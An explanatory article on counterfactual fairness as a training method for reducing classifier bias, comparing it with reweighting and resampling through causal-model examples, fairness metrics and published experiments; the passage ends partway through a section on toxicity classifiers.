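# Counterfactual fairness as a training method for reducing bias, compared with reweighting and resampling

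## What the methods try to fix and how success is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts people, texts or images into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Developers train it on past examples with known answers, then use it on new cases. A classifier is biased when its predictions or mistakes depend on a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not affect predictions. The letter A stands for the sensitive attribute throughout.

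*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on reducing such bias in classifiers for tabular data alone. One approach, counterfactual fairness, requires a model to give a person the same prediction it would have given had their sensitive attribute been different, and developers can build that requirement into training. Reweighting and resampling leave the model alone and change how much each group counts in the training data. Reweighting multiplies the influence of some examples, while resampling drops or repeats examples.

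All of these methods depart from standard training, which looks for the model with the lowest average loss. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction moves away from the right answer. A model can be highly accurate overall and still discriminate against particular groups, as Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hiring model, comparing two lines that separate the applicants to accept from those to reject. The first line is more accurate for one group of applicants than for the other, while the second is equally accurate for both. Because the two lines have the same overall accuracy, standard training does not favor the second.

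### How a model comes to treat groups differently

The simplest cause of bias is a shortage of examples from a group. If a group makes up 5% of the training set and the model gets 40% of that group wrong, those errors add only two percentage points to the overall error rate, so correcting them improves it little. What the model learns then depends mostly on larger groups. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which a model finds no pattern of success in a small group and excludes the whole group from favourable decisions.

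Training on equal numbers of examples from each group does not guarantee equal performance. For a simple classifier with a single predictive feature, *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) derives the sample sizes that bring the expected gap between two groups to zero: n₀ = (σ₀²/σ₁²)n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples from each group, and σ₀² and σ₁² measure how noisy each group's labels are. A group whose labels are four times as noisy needs four times as many examples. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues worked on chest X-rays, where standard image models miss disease more often in Black patients. They estimated how hard each group's images were to learn and collected more data accordingly. This cut the gap between groups in area under the curve, a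 measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, by between 29% and 96.5% depending on the diagnosis.

Results like this support the argument of Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*. They split the gap between groups into bias (the model is too simple for one group's pattern), variance (the sample is too small) and noise (the measured features do not fully determine the outcome). Forcing a model to equalise its errors may lower its accuracy, which in medicine can harm patients. More examples reduce variance and better measurements reduce noise, often without lowering accuracy, so they recommend that developers collect data before constraining the model.

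A model can also learn an association between group and label that holds in the training data by accident. Suppose a developer trains a model to recognise blond hair using photos in which most of the blond people are women. Features of women's faces will help predict the label, so the model may come to rely on them and do well on blond women but badly on blond men. Reweighting and resampling suit this problem because they can make every combination of sex and hair colour count equally, which removes the association from the training data.

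The hardest cause of bias to repair is past discrimination that has already shaped the labels or features. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted health care costs rather than illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, white patients tend to seek more treatment and so incur higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

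Checking accuracy by race would have missed this fault because, as Gulamali and colleagues point out, the costs were equally predictable for Black and white patients. Adding more Black patients to the training set would not have helped, since each new record would carry the same misleading label. Changing the label does help. In a sample of 1,024 records, Gulamali and colleagues found that Black and white patients in the high-risk category differed significantly when total cost was the measure of risk. The difference disappeared when the measure was the number of active chronic conditions.

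Features can mislead in the same way. Pulse oximeters, finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites them as a source of systematic racial bias in medical records.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, the paper that introduced the criterion, call removing A from the data "fairness through unawareness". This approach fails because other features act as proxies that carry information about A. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, list postcode and felony records among the proxies for race, and occupation, working hours and university faculty among those for gender. They cite studies in which omitting the attribute lowered accuracy and did not reduce discrimination.

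Deleting the sensitive attribute can even create unfairness where none existed. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a driver's car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer's model uses only colour, the insurer will charge them more. The model needs race as an input to correct this. A linear model that uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, which leaves information about aggressive driving.

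### Computing a counterfactual

Working out what a person's data would have been with a different race or sex requires a model of what race or sex affects. A structural causal model describes these effects with equations, each giving the value of one variable in terms of its causes and unobserved background factors. Kusner and colleagues write the model as a triple (U, V, F) of background factors U, observed variables V and equations F. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) also includes the probability distribution of the background factors in the model, and draws the model as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A variable is a descendant of A if a path of arrows leads from A to it.

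Take a test score X with the equation

X = 50 + 10A + U.

The attribute A is 0 or 1. People with A = 1 score ten points more than they would with A = 0, perhaps because they had access to coaching. U is everything else that affects the score, such as preparation and luck, and A does not influence it. Suppose a person with A = 0 scores 58. Finding their counterfactual score takes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction.

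1. Infer the background factors from what is known about the person. Here 58 = 50 + 0 + U, so U = 8.
2. Change the attribute. Whatever determined A in the original model, set A = 1.
3. Recompute everything that depends on A, keeping U as it was. The counterfactual score is 50 + 10 + 8 = 68.

Changing A in the person's record and leaving the score at 58 would be a mistake, because someone with A = 1 and a score of 58 has U = −2 and is therefore a weaker candidate who had coaching. Kusner and colleagues stress that two people with the same score but different values of A generally differ in their background factors too, so comparing them does not compare one person with their own counterfactual.

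In the example, the score determines U exactly, but observed data often do not. If the record showed only that the person failed, many values of U would fit, and the first step would produce a probability distribution over them.

The accuracy of the counterfactual score depends on the accuracy of the equations. If the true effect of A were four points rather than ten, the score would be 62. Kusner and colleagues concede that data alone cannot determine the right equations, because infinitely many sets fit the same observations, and several would remain possible even after experiments on every variable. They recommend treating the model as a conjecture, open to revision. Some critics also object that race and sex cannot be causes, because nobody can assign them in an experiment. Kusner and colleagues reply that a change of race in the model is shorthand for many narrower changes, some of which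 researchers can make, for instance by randomising the names on job applications.

### The definition of counterfactual fairness

With this machinery Kusner and colleagues define a predictor as counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. Ŷ is the model's prediction, as distinct from Y, the true outcome. X holds the person's other observed features. The subscript A←a′ means that the attribute has the value a′ by intervention, with all its descendants recomputed. The condition after the vertical bar is the same on both sides: it describes the person as they actually are, and fixes what one can infer about U. P is a probability because that inference may leave some uncertainty. In words, given everything known about this person, the prediction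 has the same distribution whether their attribute keeps its actual value or takes another.

Suppose a school admits everyone with a score of at least 60. The person with 58 fails, and their counterfactual with 68 passes, so the rule is not counterfactually fair, even though it does not use A. A rule that admits everyone with U of at least 5 gives both versions the same result. The school can compute U as X − 50 − 10A, which again requires knowing A. The general method is to train a model on such background factors.

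Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals, so it is stricter than requiring that the protected attribute A have no effect on average. The average effect can be zero even when a model disadvantages half the population and favours the other half by the same amount. The definition does not require accuracy, and a model that rejects every applicant satisfies it. A fairness measure is therefore of little use without a measure of accuracy.

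### Measuring the result

The ten applicants below are invented, using the equation above. The model predicts success (1) for a score of at least 60, and the label Y records whether the applicant actually succeeded.

| Applicant | A | Score | Label Y | Prediction | Counterfactual score | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72 | 1 | 1 | 82 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 66 | 1 | 1 | 76 | 1 |
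| 3 | 0 | 58 | 1 | 0 | 68 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 1 | 71 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 76 | 1 | 1 | 66 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 71 | 1 | 1 | 61 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 64 | 0 | 1 | 54 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The model predicts success for two of the five applicants with A = 0 and four of the five with A = 1, so the rates are 40% and 80%, a gap of 40 percentage points. Some authors use the ratio of the two rates, here 0.5, and compare it with the threshold of 0.8 from American rules on selection procedures. Demographic parity ignores the labels. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) objects that it rules out even a perfect predictor if the groups differ in their true rates of success for unobjectionable reasons.

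Equalized odds takes the labels into account by requiring equal true positive rates (the share of actual successes that the model predicts) and equal false positive rates (the share of actual failures for which it wrongly predicts success). The true positive rates are two out of three for A = 0 and three out of three for A = 1, a gap of 33 points. The false positive rates are zero out of two and one out of two, a gap of 50 points. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger gap, which here is 50 points. The weakness of equalized odds is that it treats the labels as correct. If they record arrests, and the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, a model can satisfy the criterion and still reproduce the pattern of policing.

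Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, so it depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are based on A alone, the model is right about four out of five applicants in each, so worst-group accuracy is 80% and shows no disparity between the groups. Many studies form groups from both the attribute and the label. The model is right about one of the two applicants with A = 1 who failed, so worst-group accuracy drops to 50% under this grouping.

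The counterfactual gap is how much, or how often, predictions change between examples and their counterfactuals. Two of the ten applicants, 3 and 9, receive a different prediction in the last column, so the gap is 20%. Counting changed decisions leaves out score changes that don't cross the threshold. If the model output the score itself, every applicant's output would change by ten points.

The table favours counterfactual fairness because the label is 1 exactly when U is at least 5, so a rule based on U would classify all ten applicants correctly and bring every gap to zero. Real labels may depend on A as well, and a model can then do well on one criterion and badly on another. Two experiments by Jung and colleagues hint at this even with standard training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a model that recognises blond hair reached 95.53% accuracy with an equalized-odds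 gap between the sexes of 47.10 points, and its predictions changed on 10.26% of photographs when an editing program altered the person's apparent sex. On LFW, another collection of faces, a model that recognises smiling had an equalized-odds gap of only 7.66 points, but its predictions changed more often, on 18.06% of photographs.

All these figures are unreliable when groups are small. Changing the prediction for one of the two failed applicants with A = 0 would move that group's false positive rate by 50 percentage points. Ferrara finds that standard audits of small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, often report violations that are essentially noise, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

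### Where each method acts

The methods differ in which part of the training calculation they change. In the table, f is the model, x an example's features, y its label, ℓ the loss and x′ a counterfactual example. The symbol u stands for the background factors together with any observed features that A does not cause.

| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Standard training | The average of ℓ(f(x), y) |
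| Reweighting | The average of w · ℓ(f(x), y), where the weight w depends on the example's group and often its label |
| Resampling | The average of ℓ(f(x), y) over a set with some examples dropped or repeated |
| Training on what A does not cause | The average of ℓ(f(u), y) |
| Counterfactual augmentation | The average loss over both x and x′, usually with the label y for each |
| Counterfactual pairing | The average of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · d(f(x), f(x′)), where d measures the difference between two outputs and λ sets the size of the penalty |

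Surveys usually sort methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing corrects a trained model. Hort and colleagues found 123 publications that used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some publications in more than one group. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) puts reweighting and resampling under pre-processing, and added loss terms under in-processing.

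Reweighting is hard to classify as either pre-processing or in-processing, because developers can fix the weights before training begins but the weights take effect only through the loss. Saini and colleagues define pre-processing broadly enough to include changes in what each example contributes to the loss, whereas Caton and Haas place reweighting on the border between the two categories. Hort and colleagues classify it as pre-processing when the weights come from the data, and as in-processing when a second model learns them during training.

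Counterfactual methods are used at all three stages. Hort and colleagues classify duplicating a dataset with the sensitive attribute swapped as pre-processing, the method of Kusner and colleagues as in-processing, and correcting a trained model's outputs to agree with its counterfactual predictions as post-processing. *CausalPre* (2025) uses a causal method that changes only the data, rebuilding the training set as if a fair world had produced it. Two papers may therefore describe the same method under different headings, and a result about "pre-processing" in general is a poor guide to any one method.

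The stage still matters to a developer with limited access to the training code. Resampling and counterfactual augmentation work with any training program because they change only the training data. Reweighting needs a program that accepts a weight for each example. Counterfactual pairing requires the developer to change the loss function, which a closed commercial system may not allow.

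## Training only on what the sensitive attribute does not cause

If a model uses only information that the sensitive attribute A does not affect, changing A cannot change its predictions. Kusner and colleagues built their training method on this observation. They prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A.

The proof is that computing a counterfactual changes only A and its descendants. Any variable W that is not a descendant of A therefore has the same distribution whichever value A is set to, and so does any prediction computed from W alone. The background factors U also qualify as inputs, because no observed variable causes them.

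Training only on features that the sensitive attribute does not cause is sufficient for counterfactual fairness, but not necessary. The insurer's linear model described earlier used car colour, which race affects, and was still fair because the race term cancelled race's effect on colour. Kusner and colleagues show that this cancellation fails when race also affects the outcome, directly or through the feature. Ordinary regression on the feature and race then reproduces that effect in its predictions.

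### The procedure

1. Draw a causal graph of A, the other features, the outcome and any hidden background factors, and choose a form for the equations.
2. Estimate the unknown coefficients in the equations from the training data.
3. Infer U for each person from their features and their value of A. If several values of U are possible, draw a number of samples from its distribution and make one copy of the person's record for each sample.
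4. Train a predictor of Y, such as a logistic regression or a neural network, on the sampled U and any observed features that A does not affect. The loss is the usual one.
5. For a new person, infer U in the same way and average the predictions over the samples.

Step 3 cannot use the person's outcome, because nobody knows it yet when the model makes a real prediction. It also needs A, so an organisation that is not allowed to record race or sex cannot use the method without changing it.

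Training still uses the recorded label, even if discrimination has shaped it. Suppose prejudiced employers reject qualified job applicants of one race, who then default on loans more often. A perfect forecast of default would not be counterfactually fair, because race partly causes default. A model trained on U predicts the label as accurately as U allows and leaves out the part of default that race causes.

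Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption. Stronger assumptions give the model more to work with.

| Level | What the developer assumes | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which observed features A affects | The features it does not affect |
| 2 | Hidden variables that influence the features with some randomness | The inferred distribution of the hidden variables |
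| 3 | Equations that determine each feature exactly, for example a function of its causes plus an error term | The error terms |

Level 1 needs no equations, but in many problems race or sex affects nearly every useful feature.

### The residual method

The simplest way to apply Level 3 is to regress each feature on A and keep the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted values. The residuals then replace the features as inputs.

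This example uses the ten invented applicants from the previous section. Because A is a single yes-or-no attribute, regressing the score on A predicts each group's average score, 57.4 for A = 0 and 69.4 for A = 1. The residual R is an applicant's score minus their group's average. Regressing the label Y on R gives Ŷ = 0.6 + 0.044R, and the model predicts success when Ŷ is at least 0.5.

| Applicant | A | Score | Residual | Ŷ | Prediction | Label Y |
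|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72 | 14.6 | 1.24 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 66 | 8.6 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 58 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 47 | −10.4 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 44 | −13.4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 81 | 11.6 | 1.11 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 76 | 6.6 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 71 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 64 | −5.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 55 | −14.4 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |

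All ten predictions are correct, whereas the cut-off of 60 on the raw score misclassified applicants 3 and 9.

The regression estimates the effect of A as 12 points instead of the true 10, because ten applicants are too few to recover it exactly. This error matters because the model is exactly fair only if its equations are correct. By the fitted equation, applicant 3 would have scored 70 with A = 1, which is again 0.6 above the group average, so Ŷ would stay at 0.63. By the true equation, they would have scored 68, and Ŷ would fall to 0.54.

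When there are several features, the developer regresses each one on A and trains on the residuals and any features that A does not affect. The method assumes that A shifts a feature without changing the distribution of the error term. If scores are also more spread out in one group, the residuals still carry information about A.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, earlier grade-point average and score on the law school entrance exam. They judged that race and sex affect both the earlier average and the exam score, so a Level 1 model had no variables to use.

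Their Level 2 model assumes a hidden variable, knowledge, that is independent of race and sex and influences the exam score and both sets of grades. They inferred each student's knowledge and predicted the first-year grade from it. For their Level 3 model, they regressed the exam score and earlier grades on race and sex, then predicted the first-year grade from the residuals. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of an error, on the fifth of the students held out for testing.

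| Model | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam score, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Residuals | Residuals of exam score and earlier grades | 0.918 |
| Latent knowledge | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Even the full model predicts these grades poorly, so the increase in RMSE from 0.873 to 0.929 is more serious than it looks. In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (2024), Tian, Wang and colleagues used 20,412 students from the same survey and found that predicting the same grade for everybody gives an RMSE of 0.940. Measured against that baseline, the latent-knowledge model had lost most of the full model's predictive power. However, the samples differ, and when Tian and colleagues ran a latent-knowledge model, its RMSE was 0.904, against 0.883 for their full model.

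To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the latent-knowledge model was the true model. They used it to generate data with each student's actual race and sex and with counterfactual ones, and compared the predictions. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, because the estimated effects of sex on the scores were very small. The unaware model's predictions followed a similar pattern, with smaller shifts. This test shows how the two baselines behave if the causal model is right, but it cannot show whether the model is right. Kusner and colleagues reply that simulations in causal inference usually assume the true model belongs to the family under study, and they leave robustness to later work.

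### How the causal model can fail

Developers cannot establish from data which equations are correct, and the hidden variables are especially doubtful. In a second example, Kusner and colleagues modelled 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. They assumed that race and one hidden factor, labelled "Criminality", explained whether officers searched, frisked or arrested a man. They do not claim a solid theoretical basis for this model. The hidden factor captures anything independent of race that predicts police behaviour, which could include poverty or a neighbourhood's policing as well as crime. A developer who trusted the label could call a model fair because it uses this factor.

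Different graphs also lead to different "fair" predictors. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, and a job leaves less time to study. One expert may think race affects study time only through jobs, while another adds a direct arrow from race to study time. The experts would compute different counterfactual study hours for the same student, and so train different models.

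The choice of causal model can affect accuracy considerably. In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) trained a model on non-descendants of sex in Adult, a set of American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy was 75.96% under a causal model with a single set of background factors, and 78.58% under one with separate sets for the features that sex affects and those it does not.

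Discarding everything downstream of A can also leave very little to predict from. On the Adult dataset, with race as the sensitive attribute, Tian and colleagues found that a latent-variable model was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a constant prediction and 79.1% for a model with all the features.

### Allowing some effects of the attribute

Treating only some of A's effects as unfair leaves more information to train on. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own may consider this effect of sex fair but still object if a department treats equally good applicants differently by sex.

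In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) require the decision to match the one a person would have received if the sensitive attribute A had differed only along the unfair paths in the causal graph. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to compute such a counterfactual in two passes. The first computes every variable with A at its starting value. The second changes A and recomputes each variable, using new values for causes on the chosen paths and first-pass values for all other causes. Both passes use the same background factors.

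A linear example with invented numbers shows what this does to a prediction. Let M and L be two features, and leave out the error terms:

M = 2A

L = 3A + 0.5M

Y = A + 2M + 4L

Suppose the arrows from A to Y and from A to M are unfair, while the arrow from A to L is fair. The unfair effect on Y is 1 directly, 2 × 2 = 4 through M, and 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4 through M and then L, for a total of 9. The fair effect is 4 × 3 = 12. Chiappa and Gillam's method subtracts 9 from the ordinary prediction for a person with A = 1 and leaves the prediction for A = 0, the baseline, unchanged. The prediction still uses the person's own M and L. Earlier methods averaged over such features or cancelled them out, which discarded information about the individual.

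Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, remove only the direct effect of A, the part that does not pass through an approved list of features. At each training step they regress the model's scores on A and on the probability of belonging to the group given the approved features, and add a penalty that pushes the coefficient of A towards zero. On Adult, the strongest penalty lowered the accuracy of boosted decision trees from about 85% to 83% and reduced the gap between the sexes in positive predictions from 10 to 6 percentage points. On a private credit dataset, the corresponding gap between people over and under 50 fell from 28 to 9 points, and precision, the share of approved customers who repaid, fell from 96% to 89%. The model needs A only during training. But if income is on the approved list, any discrimination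 that reduced a person's income still reduces their score.

The paths therefore require a moral judgement as well as a causal one, and the data may not determine how much of A's effect passes through each. When the data are consistent with several values of the effect, *PC-Fairness* (2019) computes bounds on it instead of a single value.

### Fairness under several causal models

When experts disagree about the causal model, a developer cannot expect to make predictions exactly fair under all of their models, as Russell and colleagues show. In the test-score example, suppose one expert thinks A = 1 adds ten points and another thinks it adds four. Under the first model, an applicant with A = 0 and a score of 58 must receive the same prediction as one with A = 1 and 68. Under the second, the applicant with A = 1 and 68 must receive the same prediction as one with A = 0 and 64. Repeating the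 argument links 58 to 70, 76 and so on. If a third expert estimated nine points, all whole-number scores would be linked, and only a constant prediction would satisfy all three models.

Russell and colleagues therefore allow predictions to differ by up to a tolerance ε. If a causal model leaves the counterfactual uncertain, the difference must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For models that give exact counterfactuals, training minimises

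average of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · Σⱼ max(0, |f(x) − f(x′ⱼ)| − ε)

where x′ⱼ is the person's counterfactual under causal model j. Differences smaller than ε cost nothing. This is counterfactual pairing with a tolerance and one penalty for each causal model. The developer trains the classifier with several values of λ and keeps the smallest one that meets the tolerance, since a larger value would cost accuracy for no benefit.

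A reviewer for NIPS, which published the work, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models, without an explanation of where to get one. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) partly address this for audits of trained models. They infer causal graphs from many random resamples of the data, excluding graphs that contradict expert knowledge, and report confidence bounds on counterfactual fairness over the resulting graphs. On Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, the audits identified well-known biases with high confidence even with little expert knowledge. On synthetic data, however, contrasting assumptions could support or refute an audit's conclusion.

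### Whether race and sex can be causes

Another objection applies even if everyone agrees on the causal graph. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask what it means to imagine the same person with a different race. If race is a biological trait, one can imagine changing it like eye colour, but they reject this view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that race is real but consists of a history and a position in relations of power. On their view, changing someone's race would change much of what shaped their life, so it makes no sense to hold everything else about them fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the biological view, which they consider the least defensible.

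Kusner and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection by treating a change of race as shorthand for narrower changes, such as a change in the race that an employer perceives from the name on an application. In their view, a plausible chain of causes from race to the outcome makes a claim of unfairness credible. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this assumes an agreed account of what people perceive as race, and that no such account exists. They ask developers to state which conception of race they use, whom they consulted and what harm the choice might do, but they do not reject counterfactuals altogether.

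The dispute matters in practice because a model could pass one counterfactual test for race and fail another. Changing only the name on an application leaves the applicant's school and grades as they are, while changing the person's race from birth might alter almost everything on it. The dispute affects the residual method less than the other methods, because a sceptic can read a residual as a person's standing relative to the average of their group. The sceptic would still need some other argument that people with equal standing deserve equal predictions.

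### Methods that keep more accuracy or assume less

Zuo and colleagues use every feature, including descendants of A. They compute a person's counterfactual features, average them with the real ones, and train on the averages and U. Someone who scored 58 but would have scored 68 had A been different gets 63, as does their counterfactual, so changing A cannot change the prediction. Any function that gives the same result when the two versions are swapped would also work. For features on fair paths, the developer can keep the actual values.

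In principle the average adds no information beyond U, because U already determines both versions. In the test-score example, the average is U + 55. The gain in practice probably comes from giving a simple model the information in a more convenient form and from recovering detail that an estimate of U loses. The table gives results on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, under the two causal models above. The counterfactual gap is the average change in the model's output.

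| Method | Accuracy, one set of background factors | Counterfactual gap | Accuracy, separate sets | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.36% | 0.234 | 81.65% | 0.229 |
| Non-descendants only | 75.96% | 0 by design | 78.58% | 0 by design |
| Counterfactual pairing | 78.82% | 0.087 | 79.14% | 0.082 |
| Averaged features | 79.51% | 0.013 | 79.31% | 0.016 |

Averaging recovered 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points of the accuracy that the non-descendants method lost. The results for law school grades were weaker. Under the causal model with separate background factors, averaging reduced the gap only from 0.134 to 0.108, and counterfactual pairing reduced it slightly more, to 0.099. Zuo and colleagues prove that their method is perfectly fair, but the proof assumes a known causal model, and in the experiments a neural network learned the equations from data.

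Tian and colleagues instead replace the direct arrow from A to the outcome with a hidden auxiliary variable that causes both. They fit this variable together with latent knowledge and train the predictor on the latent knowledge. A second hidden variable, tied to the first by a penalty, lets the developer trade accuracy for fairness. On Adult, accuracy rose from 72.7% for the ordinary latent-variable model to 74.8%, and one measure of the distance between predictions for different counterfactual races fell from 4.38 to 3.89. The RMSE for law school grades improved only from 0.904 to 0.902, less than the variation between runs.

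The new graph relies on the contestable assumption that the link between race and outcome comes from a cause of race that is not itself sensitive. Kusner and colleagues warn that causes of a sensitive attribute should usually count as sensitive too, and give a mother's race as an example.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) correct a model's predictions after training. They show that if a person's latent ability can be determined from their features and the sensitive attribute A, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people of equal ability, rather than across the whole population. Their counterfactuals redraw the random factors that affect a person's features, so they compare distributions of predictions and do not guarantee that each individual's prediction stays the same.

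The correction uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total change. Suppose the model predicts a higher grade for a student than for 70% of their group at the same ability. The method finds the predicted grade at that rank in each group and averages these grades, weighted by group size. If they are 3.0 and 3.4 and the groups are equally large, the student's corrected prediction is 3.2. Because ability is continuous, the method sorts people into bands. Narrow bands group people of more similar ability but contain fewer people, and halving the guaranteed limit on unfairness takes roughly eight times as much data.

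On law school data for Black and white students, the correction raised RMSE by 5.4% and removed about 99% of the unfairness at given levels of ability. The latent-knowledge model removed slightly more but raised RMSE by 8.6%. These figures depend on the estimate of ability, which came from Kusner and colleagues' model. When a neural network estimated ability instead, the correction removed only 80% of the unfairness.

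Other methods require less causal knowledge from developers. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) presents a method that needs only a graph of clusters of variables, which is easier to estimate than a graph of every variable. Training limits the largest effect of A that is consistent with the cluster graph. The method targets interventional fairness, which constrains effects across a population rather than on each individual. *FairPFN* (2025) presents a model pre-trained on synthetic causal datasets to remove the effect of A without a graph from the user. In synthetic tests, the average remaining effect was within 0.2 of zero, which is a wide margin if predictions are probabilities. The model's average rank at removing the effect was 3.0 among seven methods.

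## Training text classifiers on pairs that differ in an identity term

The methods in the previous section need a causal model to compute counterfactual examples. When the sensitive attribute appears as a word in a text, a developer can approximate a counterfactual example by replacing that word with another identity term. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied this to toxicity classifiers, which predict whether an online comment is abusive. Their standard model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Words such as "gay" occur relatively often in toxic training comments, so a model can learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

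The objection that race cannot be a cause has less force here, because swapping an identity term changes only who the text mentions, and anyone can make that edit. The test is also narrower than full counterfactual fairness, because the rest of the sentence may still contain proxies for the group.

### Three training procedures

The simplest procedure, which Garg and colleagues call blindness, replaces every identity term with the same special token. The two sentences above then become identical, so the classifier must give them the same score. This is the text version of deleting the sensitive attribute, and it has the same weakness, because other words can act as proxies for the identity. Replacing only the identity terms also leaves "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" different, because "church" and "temple" remain.

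Counterfactual augmentation keeps the identity terms in the training set and adds copies of the sentences with the term swapped and the original label. If "Some people are gay" is labeled non-toxic, "Some people are straight" is added with the same label. The extra examples teach the model that the label does not depend on the term, but the loss function is unchanged and does not directly compare the model's scores for the two sentences.

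Counterfactual pairing adds that comparison. A classifier of this kind first computes a logit g(x), which can be any number, and then converts it into a probability f(x) between 0 and 1. Training minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where x′ is a swapped version of x. The full penalty averages over all possible swaps, but to save computation Garg and colleagues drew one at random for each sentence. The strength λ sets the price of a difference in logits. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to standard training, and as λ grows, the model accepts more classification errors in order to bring the logits together. The penalty doesn't need a label for the swapped sentence.

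A probability p corresponds to a logit of ln(p/(1 − p)), so the two example sentences, rated 0.98 and 0.02, have logits of 3.89 and −3.89, a difference of 7.78. The penalty is λ times this difference, or 7.78 at λ = 1 and 0.39 at λ = 0.05. The ordinary loss for wrongly rating "Some people are gay" at 0.98 is −ln(0.02) = 3.91, about half the penalty at λ = 1. After training with λ = 5, the model rated both sentences 0.14, so the penalty was zero. The ordinary loss was then 0.15 for each sentence, down from 3.91 for the first and up from 0.02 for the second.

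Computing the penalty from logits instead of probabilities matters when the model is nearly certain. Scores of 0.98 and 0.999 differ by only 0.019 as probabilities but by 3.0 as logits, so the penalty still pushes them together.

### The toxicity experiment

Garg and colleagues used 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. They used 35 of 50 identity terms in training and kept the other 15 to test whether the benefits extended to new terms. They trained a convolutional neural network ten times for each method and averaged the results.

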